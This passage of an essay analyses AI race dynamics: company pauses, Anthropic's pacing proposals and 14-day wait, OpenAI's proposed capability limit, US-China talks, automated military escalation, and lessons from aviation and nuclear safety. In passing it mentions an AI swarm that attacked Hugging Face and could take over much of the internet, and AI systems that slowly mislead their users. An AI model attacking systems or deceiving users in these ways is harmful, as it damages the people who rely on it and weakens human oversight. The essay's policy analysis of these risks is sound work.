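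So companies in a fierce race can stop for weeks without losing their place. A company that pauses and then resumes at its old speed loses time only once, so these pauses don't show whether a company could stay slower than its rivals for years. OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents that had frightened its staff and embarrassed it in public. It is less clear what the company would have done about an equally serious problem that only its researchers knew about.

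On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more lasting measure in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could have learned little from the models available, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

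Amodei proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with the access of an employee, and check whether it kept its safety commitments.
- Companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- The United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they could verify compliance.

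Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. This fits the race models fairly well, since a company loses little by letting outsiders see what it does but could lose a lot by slowing down alone. Amodei also linked his proposal to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from staff at AI companies. Days earlier, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν* reports that employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI then spoke out too.

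Sam Altman agreed and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", as Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reports. None of them promised that day to train a model more slowly. Two days later, Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping and that competitive pressure could not justify recklessness.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic made a promise of that kind on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced several voluntary measures and asked for laws that would bind every leading company. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next large model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Business Standard reports that no incident prompted the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of restraint than the summer's pauses, although UA.News' *OpenAI and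 Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable successors during the first 14 days after training it. Reuters, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, compared this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing to 50 when the driver should stop. He now revised the 50 to 85.

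The 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model in the meantime. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, it would have done the same work in just over nine days, so the company loses less than five days. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude remain once self-improvement takes off, which would bring the total delay to about four weeks. A 90-day wait would delay research by 30 days per generation, or six months over six generations. The length of the wait therefore matters a great deal, and a rival could adopt the 14-day version with almost no delay to its own research.

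Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's practices, in what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. If so, competition for staff rewards precautions that customers don't notice. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence to lead, which encourages others to do the same. He points out that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei accepts that this works to some extent. Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

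A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) describes a series of steps, each of which would require safeguards before a company could take it. OpenAI also wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose to faster ones.

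Such a limit needs a measurement that rivals can compare. UA.News' Chinese article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. A company could also improve its agents without improving this score, by giving them better tools or more time to think. OpenAI did not say what should happen to a company that broke the limit, while Amodei wants regulators to be able to block dangerous releases.

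Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to slow down together may be forming a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Concern about collusion is reasonable here, since each generation of models costs more than the last and a slower race would save the laboratories billions. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to get rules that protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied to such criticism that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, not by arguing publicly with a suspicious electorate.

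Companies are more likely to keep to a slowdown that saves them money. The pricing programs that learned to keep prices high punished each other for undercutting, and laboratories that could observe each other's training might sustain a slower pace in a similar way. Investors don't seem to have minded the first step. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose 16 per cent on the day of the essay, according to UA.News. A broker also recommended the shares that day, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors approved of the delay.

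### Governments in the race

A government could make a slowdown legal and require every domestic company to join it, but governments have rivals too. Donald Trump rejected Amodei's first proposal the day after it appeared. *Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei All Asked to Be Slowed* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that "very negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. According to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*, he wanted to keep America's lead over China on the grounds that whoever wins in AI wins overall.

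*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. In the race model, this attitude means a high *e*. The paper adds that a race would leave less time for alignment research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

Trump was willing to accept voluntary measures. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it. The Accord might help companies check on each other, which they would need to do if they slowed down, but it doesn't limit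 how fast they develop AI.

Amodei wants both to talk with China and to restrict its access to advanced chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to act against the theft of American models. The formula *s* = Δ/*e* suggests why this combination is attractive and why it could fail. Restricting chips may widen America's lead and so give America room to be careful, but it may also increase enmity. If the lead and the enmity both doubled, the leader would be no safer than before.

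After a summit in September, the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and promised a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 11 November that the countries expected to compare methods of testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

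None of this limits what either country may build. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then both would have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations allow, because China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. The race model predicts the least caution from the leader when a rival is in that position.

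### Wars faster than people

Speed gives armies a further reason to reduce human control. If one side's weapons can fire as soon as they detect an attack, an enemy that waits for an officer's approval may lose its weapons before the officer answers. Both sides could automate even if each would prefer that both kept people in charge. Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process fits this case well, because replacing a reckless general with a cautious one would not remove the pressure to automate.

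Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, warned in *Army of None* (2018) of a "flash war", in which automated weapons escalate a conflict the way trading programs sped up the Flash Crash. Suppose each side's program answers an attack with 1.2 times the force, which might seem a sensible deterrent. Each exchange of attacks then multiplies the force by 1.44, and ten exchanges multiply it by 38. Diplomats would have more than a week to stop this if each exchange took a day, but only ten seconds if each took a second. No institution can halt two armies the way a financial exchange could halt trading during the Flash Crash.

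In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. A program that relied on the satellite data would have passed the warning on, and his superiors would have had only minutes to decide what to do.

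Rivals have shown some restraint. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily verify that the other is complying, but each benefits from complying even if the other doesn't, because a false alarm in its own AI system could start a war that destroys it. Countries don't have the same incentive with less destructive weapons, because they can survive a drone's mistake and may think it worse to lose a battle by reacting too slowly.

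### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich argue that ruthless competition need not produce dangerous AI systems. They compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, two other dangerous industries that became safer even though companies competed fiercely. The comparison is useful mainly for working out what else about those industries made them safer.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide faced a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying per flight boarded in 1968–77, and a 1 in 13.7 million chance in 2018–22. In 1978 the United States let its airlines compete on fares and routes but kept its safety rules, and flying kept getting safer. The industry had asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because too few people would fly without it.

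Airliner crashes are hard to hide, and investigators can usually learn the cause. Britain's Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months. Investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue and published their findings, so competitors could avoid the same mistake. An improved Comet returned in 1958, but Boeing's 707 entered service a few weeks later and greatly outsold it.

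Aviation also shows the danger of a regulator relying too much on the company it regulates. Boeing hurried to develop the 737 MAX because Airbus had a more efficient rival on sale, and the American regulator left much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei's embedded evaluators would work for outside organisations, which is an improvement, but they would also need to be free to report problems without the company's permission.

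Nuclear power is closer to AI in that an accident mainly harms people who never chose the supplier. American law has limited the industry's liability since 1957, so fear of lawsuits can't explain all of its caution. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators founded an institute to inspect each other's plants. They had realised that a serious accident at one plant could lead the public to demand that all of them close.

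The later sale of American reactors tested the effect of competition more directly. From the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete in electricity markets. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared the reactors and found that safety did not get worse after the sales and that some measures improved. A competitive owner loses money whenever a reactor is out of use. At $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns nearly $1 million a day, so the owner has good reason to prevent faults that would shut it down. Regulators strengthen this incentive because they can keep an unsafe plant closed.

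Things other than competition can also make people reckless. The Soviet state had no commercial rivals when it ran Chernobyl, but officials kept an earlier accident at a similar reactor secret, so the operators did not know how dangerous the design was. Secrecy between states that compete over AI could similarly prevent companies from learning about each other's failures.

AI companies share some of these conditions. They depend on each other's reputations, as nuclear operators do, and Amodei wrote that every company should behave as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. That attack was also public and quickly led to changes. But an AI system that slowly misleads its users leaves no obvious damage, and a laboratory may be the only one to see what a model does before release.

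The other conditions for restraint are mostly missing. Courts have not settled who must pay when an AI agent harms a third party, and the largest harms would cost more than any company could pay. No American regulator can withdraw a model from use the way aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Amodei argued for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which must pass tests before they carry passengers.

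An AI regulator would have to work faster than aviation regulators do. An airliner design stays in service for decades, so the lessons of one crash protect passengers for many years, but developers replace AI models within months. Airliners also tend to crash one at a time, so regulators can ground a type of aircraft after one or two crashes. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause failures at thousands of companies on the same day.
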